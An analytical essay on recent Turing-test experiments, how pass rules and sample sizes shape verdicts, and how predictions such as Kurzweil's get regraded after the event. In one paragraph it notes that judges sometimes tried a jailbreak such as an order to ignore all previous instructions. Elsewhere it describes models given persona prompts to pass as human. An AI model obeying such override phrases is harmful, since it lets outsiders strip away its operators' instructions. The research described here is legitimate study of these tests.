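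Jones and Bergen think the prompt does not undermine the result, because every program needs instructions from somebody and a human also wrote ELIZA's lines. They add that engineers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. Both points seem right, but they support a claim about GPT-4.5 and its prompt together, so the 73 per cent is not a property of the model alone.

ELIZA's 23 per cent is surprising for a program with no understanding of the conversation, and GPT-4o, a far more capable system, did no better. Many judges who chose ELIZA as the human explained that it did not behave as they expected an AI to, and one found it too rude. By the 2020s, people had learnt to associate AI with polite and fluent help, so an unhelpful program from the 1960s could benefit from seeming unlike a modern chatbot. Some judges may also have been careless.

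The judges mostly made small talk. In 61 per cent of games they asked about daily activities or personal details such as the other player's job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19 per cent they asked outright whether the player was human. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind that make up most of Turing's sample exchange. The reasons judges gave for their verdicts most often concerned style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase (27 per cent), and another 23 per cent concerned how the conversation flowed.

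The popular questions were not the most revealing. Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that models imitate such answers easily because their training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its prompt, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so the figures don't prove that the tactics worked. Judges were also accurate when they took a player's ignorance of something as a sign that the player was human, because a modern model has to hide what it knows to pass, as Turing expected of his machine.

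The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific judges. They asked more questions about logic and maths, but they also did better with almost every other kind of question, probably because the judge and the other human player attended the same university and the judge could ask about campus slang or where to have lunch. GPT-4.5 with its persona still won more than two thirds of its games against students.

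### Fifteen minutes

Critics of the first results could say that five minutes gave judges too little time, so Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered study with 205 new Prolific participants, who played 396 games. Every game lasted fifteen minutes, with no option to finish early, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used the newer GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

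GPT-5 had a win rate of 59 per cent, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Both language models met the same condition for passing as before. GPT-5's lead over the foils was only marginally significant after Jones and Bergen corrected for multiple comparisons, and it was much smaller than GPT-4.5's lead in the five-minute games. The drop could be due to the extra time, the change of model, or both.

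The comparison is cleaner for Llama, because the model, the prompt and the source of participants stayed the same. Its win rate among Prolific judges was 65 per cent in five-minute games and 56 per cent in fifteen-minute games. With about 140 to 150 games in each study, that nine-point gap could be due to chance. But ELIZA's rate also fell, from 27 to 17 per cent, and in the original games judges had been more accurate against Llama in longer conversations. Together, these results suggest that extra time helps judges somewhat, but there is no sign that tripling the time is enough to expose a well-prompted model.

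### Trials that the judges won

Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite result in a study first posted in January 2025 and revised in August 2026. They aimed to follow Turing's 1950 instructions more closely than anyone had before, particularly by running the man-and-woman game, whose error rate Turing had left for others to measure. They recruited people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and, after exclusions, had 185 participants in 37 man-and-woman games and 37 games with a computer. Each person took part once. The judge sat in a separate room with a laptop for each hidden player and could take as long as necessary. Because Turing had advised against expert judges in 1952, they kept students and staff in computer science and philosophy out of the games with a computer.

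The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released in 2023. Judges identified it correctly in 36 of 37 games, so it won under 3 per cent of the time. In the man-and-woman game, judges were right in only 16 of 37 games, so the men fooled them 57 per cent of the time. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps these two scores, but the abstract and the statistical analysis make clear which score belongs to which game.) The men's score is not significantly different from the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. The machine's score is far below both the men's score and 50 per cent, so it fails by either standard.

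Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers found that machines passed. Their own judges took about 14 minutes on average to identify the computer and 24 minutes to identify the man, and only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. This shows that people like to take longer than five minutes when there is no time limit, but not that the extra time makes them more accurate. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between the length of a game and the judge's accuracy, although with so few short games they could hardly have detected one. When Jones and Bergen gave judges fifteen minutes, about as long as Temtsin's judges chose to spend, they still could not reliably pick out GPT-5 or Llama.

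The model and its prompt seem a better explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at the university, but also to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and seldom to ask a question back. Jones and Bergen's persona, by contrast, used slang. GPT-4o, a later model, won only 21 per cent of its games in San Diego when it had no persona. In another three-party test of the same generation of models, reported in Restrepo Echavarría's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing test* (2025), the judge identified the machine in nine of ten seven-minute games. The paper gives ChatGPT-4 a 0.98 per cent chance of passing the test, but ten games are very few, and the figure is really the chance that somebody guessing at random would be right exactly nine times out of ten.

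Temtsin and colleagues also think their result may extend to other language models, arguing that progress has become incremental and that a retest may not be worthwhile for several more generations. The fifteen-minute games with GPT-5 are evidence against this. The Temtsin study is still good evidence about GPT-4-Turbo with one formal prompt, and its laboratory setting prevented some problems of online tests, such as a judge answering the phone partway through.

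Di Maio and colleagues changed the format much more. In their "Turing Hotel", reported in March 2026, 17 people and 19 AI agents chatted online in groups of four for three minutes, with no set topic. Nobody knew how many of the others were human. At the end, everyone, including the AI agents, had to identify the humans in their group. The agents ran on four fairly small models that anyone can download. The largest had about 20 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the Llama model in San Diego.

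People reached an accuracy of 72 per cent and the AI agents 47 per cent. The human figure is less impressive than it looks. Di Maio and colleagues say they counted an answer as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else, so a random guess would have a one in eight chance of being right. But they also report that half of the participants whom people named as human were AI agents, and that people found about two thirds of the real humans. These figures are consistent if the 72 per cent is the share of individual labels that were right and about 28 per cent of the players whom people judged were human. In that case, calling every other player a machine would also have scored 72 per cent. The study is clearer about what gave the agents away. People wrote about five words per message, while the agents wrote more than three times as many and made about half as many spelling mistakes.

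### A prompt written by the machine

A Finnish study from September 2026 took a new approach to answer length and choice of persona. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the machine to fail and preregistered the prediction that judges would do better than chance. Models have seen far less Finnish than English in training, and the Finnish that people speak with friends differs markedly from the formal written language. Earlier research without computers had also found that majority Finns were hard to imitate, even for second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country.

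They had the model write the persona. They gave it the same description of the experiment that the human players received and asked it to write a prompt that would let a language model play the part credibly. They used that prompt in every game, adding only an instruction to match the approximate length of the human's answer.

Thirty-six people, recruited through Tampere University, completed the test online in May 2026. Most of those who had signed up used language models at least monthly. Each participant judged one pair of players while also answering questions from another judge. The judge wrote a question, both answers appeared at the same moment, and the judge said which player seemed human, how certain they were and why. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Seventeen verdicts were correct and sixteen were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three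 as undecided because the judges had said they were uncertain. They had decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, so it passed. With so few games, however, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about a third and two thirds.

The games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average, barely more than the San Diego judges asked in five minutes. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games allowed about eleven. The length of a game is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly a judge has questioned the players, especially when judges spend part of the time answering questions themselves.

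Many judges went wrong by trusting the style of the writing. Half of them began by judging the language, and when they relied on it they were wrong considerably more often than right. They took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but the model could produce it too. Segersven and Henttonen give the example of a judge who cited a missing comma and a casual word form, roughly equivalent to "gonna". Judges did slightly better when they looked for a personal history with memories and tastes. They seemed to do best when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, but only 24 of 178 questions did this, and the advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

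In the Finnish test, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role and played it well enough that judges did no better than chance. This is relevant to Bergen's remark that models may not know what it takes to seem human. But the model was explicitly asked to devise a role, and the instruction about length removed one of the clues that had exposed the agents in the Turing Hotel. The answers also appeared together, so the judge could not use typing speed as a clue. The result might have been different without these conditions.

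### Judges with special knowledge

Nearly all the judges so far were strangers to the players and had no particular expertise. Wellyanto and colleagues instead recruited friends and colleagues of one of the paper's authors, and had a language model imitate that author using ten years of the author's messages. Each judge chatted with two hidden players for up to ten minutes and had to decide which was the author. When the real author played against the model, judges chose the author in 13 of 20 games and the model in the other 7, or 35 per cent. When the model played against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, judges chose the model in 7 of 10 games.

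Wellyanto and colleagues stress that neither result differs significantly from chance, and they present the study mainly as a new kind of test. The rules also limited friends' use of their greatest advantage, personal knowledge. Players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and in the human games that came first, the researchers disqualified anyone who turned to personal questions unrelated to the topic. They designed the task to discourage questions such as what the judge gave the author for a birthday, because one answer could end the game. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely a particular person was to have written them. In that project, current methods failed against acquaintances but did far better against strangers.

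Knowledge of a subject can help in the same way. Segersven and Henttonen mention a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which a language model used climbing slang fluently and got its facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This fits the advantage the San Diego students had over the Prolific judges, since a judge who belongs to a small community knows things about its members that rarely get written down.

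In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2022) apply Turing-like tests to vision as well as language and conclude that the gap between humans and machines is narrowing. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. Because the tests include vision, the overall conclusion is not directly comparable with a win rate from a three-party conversation.

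Jones and Bergen would like to see two further tests, one lasting an hour or more and one with experts in AI or psychology as judges. None of the studies described here reports a long test with expert judges on a model released in 2026. The Finnish games come closest in length, but their judges were lay people who asked few questions. Experts might not do much better. In San Diego, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably made a judge more accurate. In the Turing Hotel, 13 of the 17 people worked or studied in computing, and their accuracy was almost identical to the overall figure. But these were people who happened to know something about AI, and they had at most fifteen minutes to use that knowledge. Practice might matter more than background, and Jones and Bergen gave their judges no feedback between rounds, so a judge who fell for the slang in the first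 game couldn't learn from the mistake.

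## Why can one result count as both a pass and a failure?

When GPT-4.5 played without a persona prompt in San Diego, judges took it for the human in 36 per cent of games. That is above the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast but below the 50 per cent at which judges would choose the machine as often as the human. Two writers who agree on what happened in the games can therefore report opposite results if one uses 30 per cent as the pass mark and the other uses 50.

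The table applies several rules to four win rates from the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran, with both groups of judges combined.

| Pass rule | GPT-4.5 with persona (73%) | Llama with persona (56%) | GPT-4.5 without persona (36%) | ELIZA (23%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30%, the figure in Turing's forecast | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| At least 50%, level with the foils | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
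| At least as often as men fool judges in the man-and-woman game, if that is 20% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, if men fool judges 40% of the time | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The same, if men fool judges 57% of the time | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last three rows use Turing's comparison with a man imitating a woman, which needs a measured baseline. The 20 and 40 per cent baselines are invented. The 57 per cent comes from the New Zealand games of Temtsin and colleagues, in which men fooled the judge 21 times out of 37, or 56.8 per cent. Llama's exact rate was 56.3 per cent, so it fails by half a point. That failure is very weak evidence, because with only 37 games the men's true rate could be anywhere between about 41 and 71 per cent. Temtsin and colleagues also used different judges from Jones and Bergen and set no time limit. A fair comparison would need man-and-woman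 games played under the same conditions as the machine's games, and Jones and Bergen ran none.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games, which is a failure if passing means that judges can't tell the machine from the person. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right in 73 per cent of games, so the two players clearly differed. Jones and Bergen reply that if two real people played against each other, one might well seem more human than the other. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passes for human. But anyone who forecasts that judges will be "unable to distinguish" machines from people should say whether a machine that wins too often would count.

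### What a pass rule has to fix

A pass rule has to specify at least seven things, each of which can change the verdict on the same machine: the number of parties, the length of the conversation, the judges, the human foils, what the machine's prompt may contain, the threshold for passing, and the number of games.

A score of 50 per cent means different things in three-party and two-party tests. In a three-party test, the judge chooses between a machine and a person, so their win rates add up to 100 per cent and 50 per cent is parity. In a two-party test, a judge may call every partner human, so parity means that judges call the machine human as often as they do real people. In the first San Diego study, a two-party test, GPT-4 scored 49.7 per cent and real people scored 66 per cent, so GPT-4 fell short of parity.

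Much of the argument is about how long the test should last. The 2002 bet between Kurzweil and Kapor provides for two-hour interviews, and *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) also calls for longer conversations, arguing that they give judges more evidence. That is plausible, but the experiments offer only weak support. Even in the fifteen-minute games in San Diego, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, although games that short are a poor guide to two-hour interviews. The 2025 paper would also add voice and video, which Turing deliberately excluded. A text-only program would fail such a test however well it conversed.

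The choice of judges can move a machine across either of the main thresholds. Llama with its persona won 45 per cent of games with undergraduate judges and 65 per cent with Prolific judges, which put it below parity with the first group and above it with the second. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 28 per cent with undergraduates and 42 per cent with Prolific judges, on either side of Turing's 30 per cent threshold. A rule should also specify whether judges earn anything for a correct answer. Jones and Bergen suggest that higher stakes might make judges more discerning, and note that Turing gave no details about incentives.

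The judge could also be a machine. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) uses 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego games as a benchmark for language models acting as judges. These models read finished transcripts and can't ask their own questions, so this is a different test, even though the players are the same.

The result depends partly on the foils, the people the machine competes against. Suppose a machine wins 70 per cent of its games against terse foils and 40 per cent against chatty ones. If the pass mark is 50 per cent, the machine passes when half the foils are terse, with 55 per cent overall, but fails when only a fifth are, with 46 per cent. The foils' instructions also matter. Jones and Bergen interpret some passages of Turing's paper to mean that both a man and the machine should pose as women. They think this would probably make the judge's task harder, since both players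 would be deceiving the judge.

Forbidding prompts would make little sense because, as Jones and Bergen point out, a language model without one would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. The rules have to limit how much help the prompt may give and how many prompts the engineers may try first. If the engineers tried dozens of combinations of prompt and model and reported the best score, part of that score would be luck. Jones and Bergen avoided this by choosing their prompt and models in an exploratory study and then running new games. For a forecast that "a computer will pass", any prompt should probably count, since engineers are free to write one.

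### Why small studies pass more easily

Under the rule that Jones and Bergen used, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. An experimenter can therefore get a pass by running too few games to detect a difference.

Suppose a machine wins 45 per cent of 100 games. The 95 per cent interval, which is roughly the range of true win rates that fit the result, is

45 ± 1.96 × √(45 × 55 / 100), or about 35 to 55 per cent.

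The interval includes 50, so the machine passes. If it wins 45 per cent of 1,000 games, the calculation becomes

45 ± 1.96 × √(45 × 55 / 1,000), or about 42 to 48 per cent.

A larger trial narrows the confidence interval, so a machine with the same win rate can fail because the interval now excludes 50 per cent. With a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level, a machine needs 474 wins in 1,000 games to pass, but only 42 in 100 or 6 in 20. A machine with a true win rate of 45 per cent would pass a 100-game trial about three times in four and a 1,000-game trial about one time in fifteen. An experimenter who hopes for a pass therefore has a reason to keep the trial small.

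The 100-game example is close to a real case. Llama with its persona won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, or 45 per cent, and passed. At the same rate, it would have failed over a little more than 300 games. Two results from different studies also show the effect of sample size. In the Wellyanto study, the model that imitated one of the researchers won 7 of 20 games, or 35 per cent, which was not significantly different from chance. GPT-4.5 without a persona won almost the same share in San Diego, 50 of 141 games, which was significantly below chance.

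The games with ELIZA solve only part of the problem. They show that the study could detect a gap of 27 points from parity, but it could not reliably detect a gap of 5. Combining the rule with Turing's figure of 30 per cent would also mean that ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, has passed. It won 20 of its 73 games against Prolific judges, or 27 per cent, which is not significantly below 30 per cent.

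Requiring a win rate significantly above 50 per cent would be too strict, because a machine that matched the human foils exactly would nearly always fail, however many games it played. Jones and Bergen also checked for this, but said they knew of nobody who had proposed it as a condition for passing.

A better rule would set a margin in advance and require the whole interval to lie above it. Medical researchers use this method, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. If the margin is ten points below parity, the lower end of the interval must be above 40 per cent. A machine that wins 45 per cent of 100 games then fails, because its interval starts at 35 per cent. With the same win rate over 1,000 games it passes, because the interval starts at 42 per cent. Somebody still has to choose the margin, but a small trial no longer makes it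 easier to pass.

### Did Turing's forecast come true?

Turing correctly predicted what machines would be able to do, but his date was about twenty-five years too early. Nobody has shown that his prediction about storage was right.

Turing's forecast allowed judges to be right up to 70 per cent of the time. They were right 27 per cent of the time when GPT-4.5 used a persona. The least favourable five-minute result for a machine with a persona was Llama's with the undergraduates, who were right 55 per cent of the time. Neither group was a random sample of interrogators, but both results are well below Turing's limit.

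Turing wrote that it would "be possible to programme computers" to play this well, so one successful machine is enough to fulfil his forecast. The New Zealand judges who identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games did not refute him, because the forecast can be true even if many other machines fail. The two experiments gave conflicting results on how well language models do in the test, but not on whether Turing's forecast has come true.

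Turing's forecast holds up less well on the date. "About fifty years" from 1950 means about 2000, and in none of the trials described so far did a program reach 30 per cent by then. The Loebner Prize's silver medal went unclaimed, but that doesn't settle the matter, because winning it required a program to fool half the judges. The forecast could hardly ever be wrong if a grader accepted the defence that such a program was possible in 2000 but nobody happened to write it. Turing himself also proposed doing the experiment at the end of the century.

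The storage figure of 10⁹ bits creates a different problem, because Llama-3.1-405B far exceeds it. The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that engineers adjust in training. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or about 6,500 times Turing's figure. Engineers can compress the parameters to 4 bits each with some loss of quality, but the model would still take up about 1,600 times Turing's figure.

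If the memory figure was a condition, Llama's success doesn't fulfil the forecast at any date. But the wording suggests that it was an aside, since the phrase stands between commas and seems to describe the computers Turing expected people to have. Later in the paper, Turing wrote that he "should be surprised if more than" 10⁹ was needed to play the game satisfactorily. That remark is better read as a second prediction, about how much memory the game needs, which could be wrong even if the first was right.

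Llama does not refute this second prediction, because a machine with less storage might also succeed. At 16 bits per parameter, a language model that fitted into 10⁹ bits would have about 62 million parameters, and none of the trials described here reports a result for one that small. ELIZA would fit easily, but it won only 23 per cent of its games. Turing's view of speed now looks less accurate than his storage prediction. He thought the machines of 1950 probably did not need to be any faster, but Llama performs roughly 400 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word it writes.

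### Measuring without a pass mark

A win rate of 50 per cent is compatible with two kinds of failure, which *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. In a failure of encoding, the machine and the human write so similarly that nothing in the text reveals which is which. In a failure of readout, the texts differ but the judges miss the differences. The paper proposes replacing the single verdict with separate measurements of the text and of the judge.

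To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues used written answers to eight Strange Stories, short scenes in which the reader has to explain why a character lies, jokes or misunderstands. They paired answers by GPT-4 or GPT-5 with human answers to the same story, and kept only correct answers so that judges could not rely on mistakes to tell them apart. Each of 3,824 people judged one pair. Some had to pick the human's answer and others the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges.

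The researchers measured encoding by training a simple statistical model to predict the author from twelve features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. The model was right 98 per cent of the time for GPT-4's answers and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5's, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They measured how well judges told the answers apart with d′ (d-prime), which is zero for a judge who guesses and rises as the judge improves. Among people looking for the human's answer, d′ fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. For a judge with no preference for the first or second answer, those values mean roughly 71 and 55 per cent correct. When GPT-5 judged answers by GPT-5, it had a d′ of 2.01, or well over 80 per cent correct.

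The texts therefore contained plenty of evidence that people missed. To measure readout, Zhao and colleagues trained similar models to predict the judges' choices from the same twelve features, then checked whether judges relied on the features that revealed the author. People still gave weight to length, which had distinguished GPT-4 from humans but did not distinguish GPT-5. The researchers also measured "meta-readout", or how well judges' explanations match the features that predict their choices. People did better on this than GPT-5, which often named the right features but was wrong about which way some of them had influenced its choices.

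The question judges had to answer also affected the results. With GPT-5, judges looking for the AI's answer had a d′ of 0.77, which means they were right about 65 per cent of the time, while judges looking for the human's answer were right 55 per cent of the time. GPT-5 therefore comes closer to parity when the experimenter asks "Which is the human?", so the wording of the question is an eighth thing a pass rule has to specify.

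Encoding accuracy has some advantages for a forecaster. It is measured on a continuous scale, and it doesn't depend on who the judges are or how familiar they have become with AI writing. Somebody could forecast that encoding accuracy on a fixed set of stories will fall below 60 per cent by 2030, and anyone with the data and the method could check the forecast.

However, the accuracy depends on the twelve features. If it fell to 50 per cent, these features would no longer reveal the author, but a richer set still might. The evidence of a trend is also weak. The 95 per cent interval for the fall between GPT-4 and GPT-5 runs from 0.4 to 11 points, and Zhao and colleagues collected new human answers for the GPT-5 comparison, so some of the change could be due to the new human answers.

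The bigger problem is that nobody could question the writers, and nobody told the models to imitate a person. GPT-5's answers stood out mainly for their dense punctuation and lack of typing errors, and a line in the prompt could probably change both. A forecast of encoding accuracy under these conditions would be about how language models write when they have not been told to pass for human, and it could come true or fail whether or not they could pass if told to.

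## How do predictions get redefined after the event?

When a forecast names a date but no pass rule, somebody has to choose the rule later, often after seeing the result. Retrospective redefinition means reinterpreting a prediction once people know the outcome. People can loosen the condition if they want the prediction to have come true, or tighten it if they want it to have failed. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because the original wording usually allows several readings and people tend to notice the one that suits them.

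### Eugene Goostman

The best-known case of loosening took place on 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, when the University of Reading held a contest between five programs at the Royal Society in London. Each of the 30 judges played five five-minute rounds, chatting with a program and a human at the same time, so each program had 30 conversations. The winner was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot from 2001 that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Ten of the 30 judges, or 33 per cent, took it for a human.

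The next day, the organisers announced in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. They wrote that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time in a series of five-minute keyboard conversations. Turing had used both numbers to forecast what machines would manage by about 2000, but the organisers used them to define a pass. The change is easy to miss because the numbers come from Turing's paper. A standard of parity with the human players would have required Goostman to convince 15 judges instead of 10. Turing's own standard would have required a comparison with games played by a man and a woman, which the contest did not include.

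The organisers lowered the threshold to a level their winner could meet, but they also set strict conditions that ruled out its rivals. Kevin Warwick, their spokesman, expected people to object that an earlier program had already passed. He replied that this event had more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, independent verification and no topics set in advance. These requirements are sensible, and the early Loebner contests would have failed the last one.

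In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at the college, named an earlier rival to Goostman, a chatbot called PARRY that played a person with schizophrenia. He said it fooled 48 per cent of psychiatrists in 1972. If 30 per cent is the pass mark, PARRY has a claim to have passed 42 years before Goostman. Shanahan also objected, rightly, that Turing never set 30 per cent as a pass mark. But he made the test stricter himself when he said Turing would have required much longer conversations for human-level AI, because Turing's 1950 paper leaves open how long a decisive test should be.

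Even under the organisers' rule, Goostman passed by only one judge. It fooled ten of 30 judges; fooling nine would have given it exactly 30 per cent, and the rule required more than that. A program that fools 25 per cent of judges in the long run would fool ten or more out of 30 about one time in five. The organisers also tested five programs. If all five had a true rate of 25 per cent and their results were independent, at least one would have fooled ten or more judges about two times in three.

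The other main objection was to Goostman's persona. Vladimir Veselov, who led the development, explained that Goostman could claim to know anything, but his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Like the persona that Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4, this one broke none of Turing's rules, but fooling judges this way is weak evidence that a program can converse as well as an adult.

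Kurzweil stood to gain from the announcement because he had bet $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029. People around the world wrote to congratulate him, but he did not accept the win. In his 2014 response, he called the announcement premature and argued that having the program pose as a child with English as a second language effectively restricted the conversation, even though Warwick had said the topics were unrestricted. He added that a program could easily fool naive judges in five minutes. He also published his own chat with Goostman. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl after two were added to the two already there, the program answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. It asked him three times where he lived, twice after he had told it.

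Kapor, his opponent, agreed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that when the Long Now Foundation, which hosts the bet, asked on Twitter whether Goostman settled it, Kapor answered "Not at all". The two men expected opposite outcomes but had agreed on written rules twelve years earlier, so neither had much room to reinterpret the result.

The Reading contest is some evidence about Turing's forecast. At face value, it means that a program reached his figure about fourteen years after 2000, well before GPT-4.5 did. But the program fooled ten of 30 judges, and with so few judges its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 51 per cent, so the contest can't establish that date with much confidence.

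### Harder tests after 2025

Judges in San Diego took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, well above Turing's 30 per cent, and critics turned to the test's other conditions. They most often ask for longer conversations and expert judges. Both changes may well make a better test, but they count as redefinition if the critic adopted them only after seeing the result.

Some critics had adopted stricter conditions long before the San Diego results. Kurzweil described complaints about inexperienced judges and short interviews in 1990, agreed to two-hour interviews in 2002 and raised both points against Goostman in 2014. If he refuses to count the San Diego games as a pass, he is applying a rule he has held for decades, even though it goes against his own interest. Shanahan called for much longer conversations eleven years before the San Diego results. Temtsin and colleagues let their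 judges take as long as they liked in a study first posted in January 2025, two months before those results.

An early demand is useful only if it is specific. "Much longer conversations" clearly excludes five minutes and includes two hours, but it doesn't settle whether the fifteen-minute games with GPT-5 were long enough. A critic who said "longer" in 2014 can therefore still decide in 2026 whether fifteen minutes counts.

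People who asked for an hour of questioning or a panel of experts only after reading about GPT-4.5 have a weaker case. They may be right that five minutes of questioning by an undergraduate shows little, but they can't fairly say that an earlier forecast of a pass has failed unless its wording or context already included their condition. They also can't cite Turing in support of using experts, since in 1952 he wanted a jury that knew little about machines.

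An online discussion of the 2025 results shows how easily a reader can switch standards after the event. One commenter wrote that nobody should say AI had passed until it did so under the much stricter conditions of a question on a forecasting site. Another quoted Turing's passage about an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. The first then agreed that it seemed fair to let Turing define the term and that AI had apparently passed. But Turing's passage was a forecast, so the commenter had replaced a strict rule written in advance with a loose one that Turing never proposed.

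Jones and Bergen also want harder tests, but they present these as further experiments and still count GPT-4.5 as having passed the test they ran. Asking for a harder test does not change an old forecast if the person asking accepts the result of the easier one.

### The AI effect

This kind of tightening has a long history in AI. The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck observed in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of the field, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play a good game of draughts, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. If people respond this way to every achievement, a prediction that machines will never be intelligent can't be proved wrong.

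The usual reply is that a solved task may have been a poor measure, and chess is the best example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Kurzweil had correctly forecast that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, but Hofstadter's link between chess and general intelligence was wrong. People who stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence after 1997 were therefore responding to evidence. Because Hofstadter had written down his guess, anyone could see which belief that evidence had disproved.

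Someone who thinks less of the Turing test since 2025 can give the same reply. A language model with a good persona prompt can win a short typed conversation while lacking abilities that many people expected a winner to have, so winning must be weaker evidence of those abilities than they had supposed. This makes a pass less significant, but the machine still passed. Somebody who forecast in 2015 that a machine would win half its five-minute games by 2025 was right, even if nobody now cares about five-minute games. The AI effect becomes retrospective redefinition when people use the low value of an achievement to deny that it happened.

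### Kurzweil's marks for himself

In 2014, Kurzweil refused to loosen the Turing test, but he has graded his other predictions much more generously. His record is unusually informative because he makes many dated predictions, grades them himself and explains the grades.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009 at length. In January 2010 he told a blogger that the book had made 108 predictions for 2009, as the journalist John Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil rated 89 of them entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 just wrong. In October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he divided the same book's text into predictions differently and counted 147 for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.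 If the first two groups count as successes, his score was 94 per cent in January and 86 per cent in October.

Kurzweil mostly used the grade "essentially correct" for late predictions that he expected to come true within a year or a few years. He justified this by saying that he had made his predictions by decade. For example, he had forecast that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. IBM was building such a machine and planned to start it up in 2012.

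Many of the other grades depend on the meaning of an ordinary word. Kurzweil marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct because he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. He also marked as correct the prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing iPods worn as pins and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would commonly use translation software to talk by phone across languages. Two such apps came out in June and October 2009, and he argued that "commonly used" did not mean ubiquitous.

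Kurzweil defended a prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use in the same way, although his own essay cites a forecast that one leading type would make up 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum, called such defences lawyerly and gave a further example. In February 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be small enough to sit in people's clothing and surroundings. This was literally false. It was true in 2010 if it meant only that people would carry small devices that do a computer's work, but smartphones were already on sale when he said it, so on that reading the audience learnt almost nothing about the future.

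Kurzweil complained, fairly, that his critics tended to pick out five or seven failures and ignore the rest of his predictions. The remedy was for someone else to grade all of them.

### Nine volunteers and 172 statements

Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier studied the database of AI forecasts with Sotala, organised that grading. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered through two internet forums, and nine did the work. Each received the statements in a different random order and judged as many as they wished on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. The nine made 531 judgements in total, and one of them judged all 172 statements. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, made 204 more judgements but could choose which statements to judge, so Armstrong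 trusted its results less.

| Grader | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 86% | 2% (a further 12% partially correct) | None |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% | The rest |

Late predictions explain little of the gap, because Armstrong gave every prediction until 2011 to come true. Armstrong and colleagues consider 42 per cent impressive for such specific predictions made ten years ahead, and conclude that Kurzweil forecasts fairly well but grades himself badly. Their claim that he forecasts fairly well is hard to check, because nobody knows what share of these predictions an informed person would have got right in 1999. Some were easy, such as the prediction that most local roads would still be conventional.

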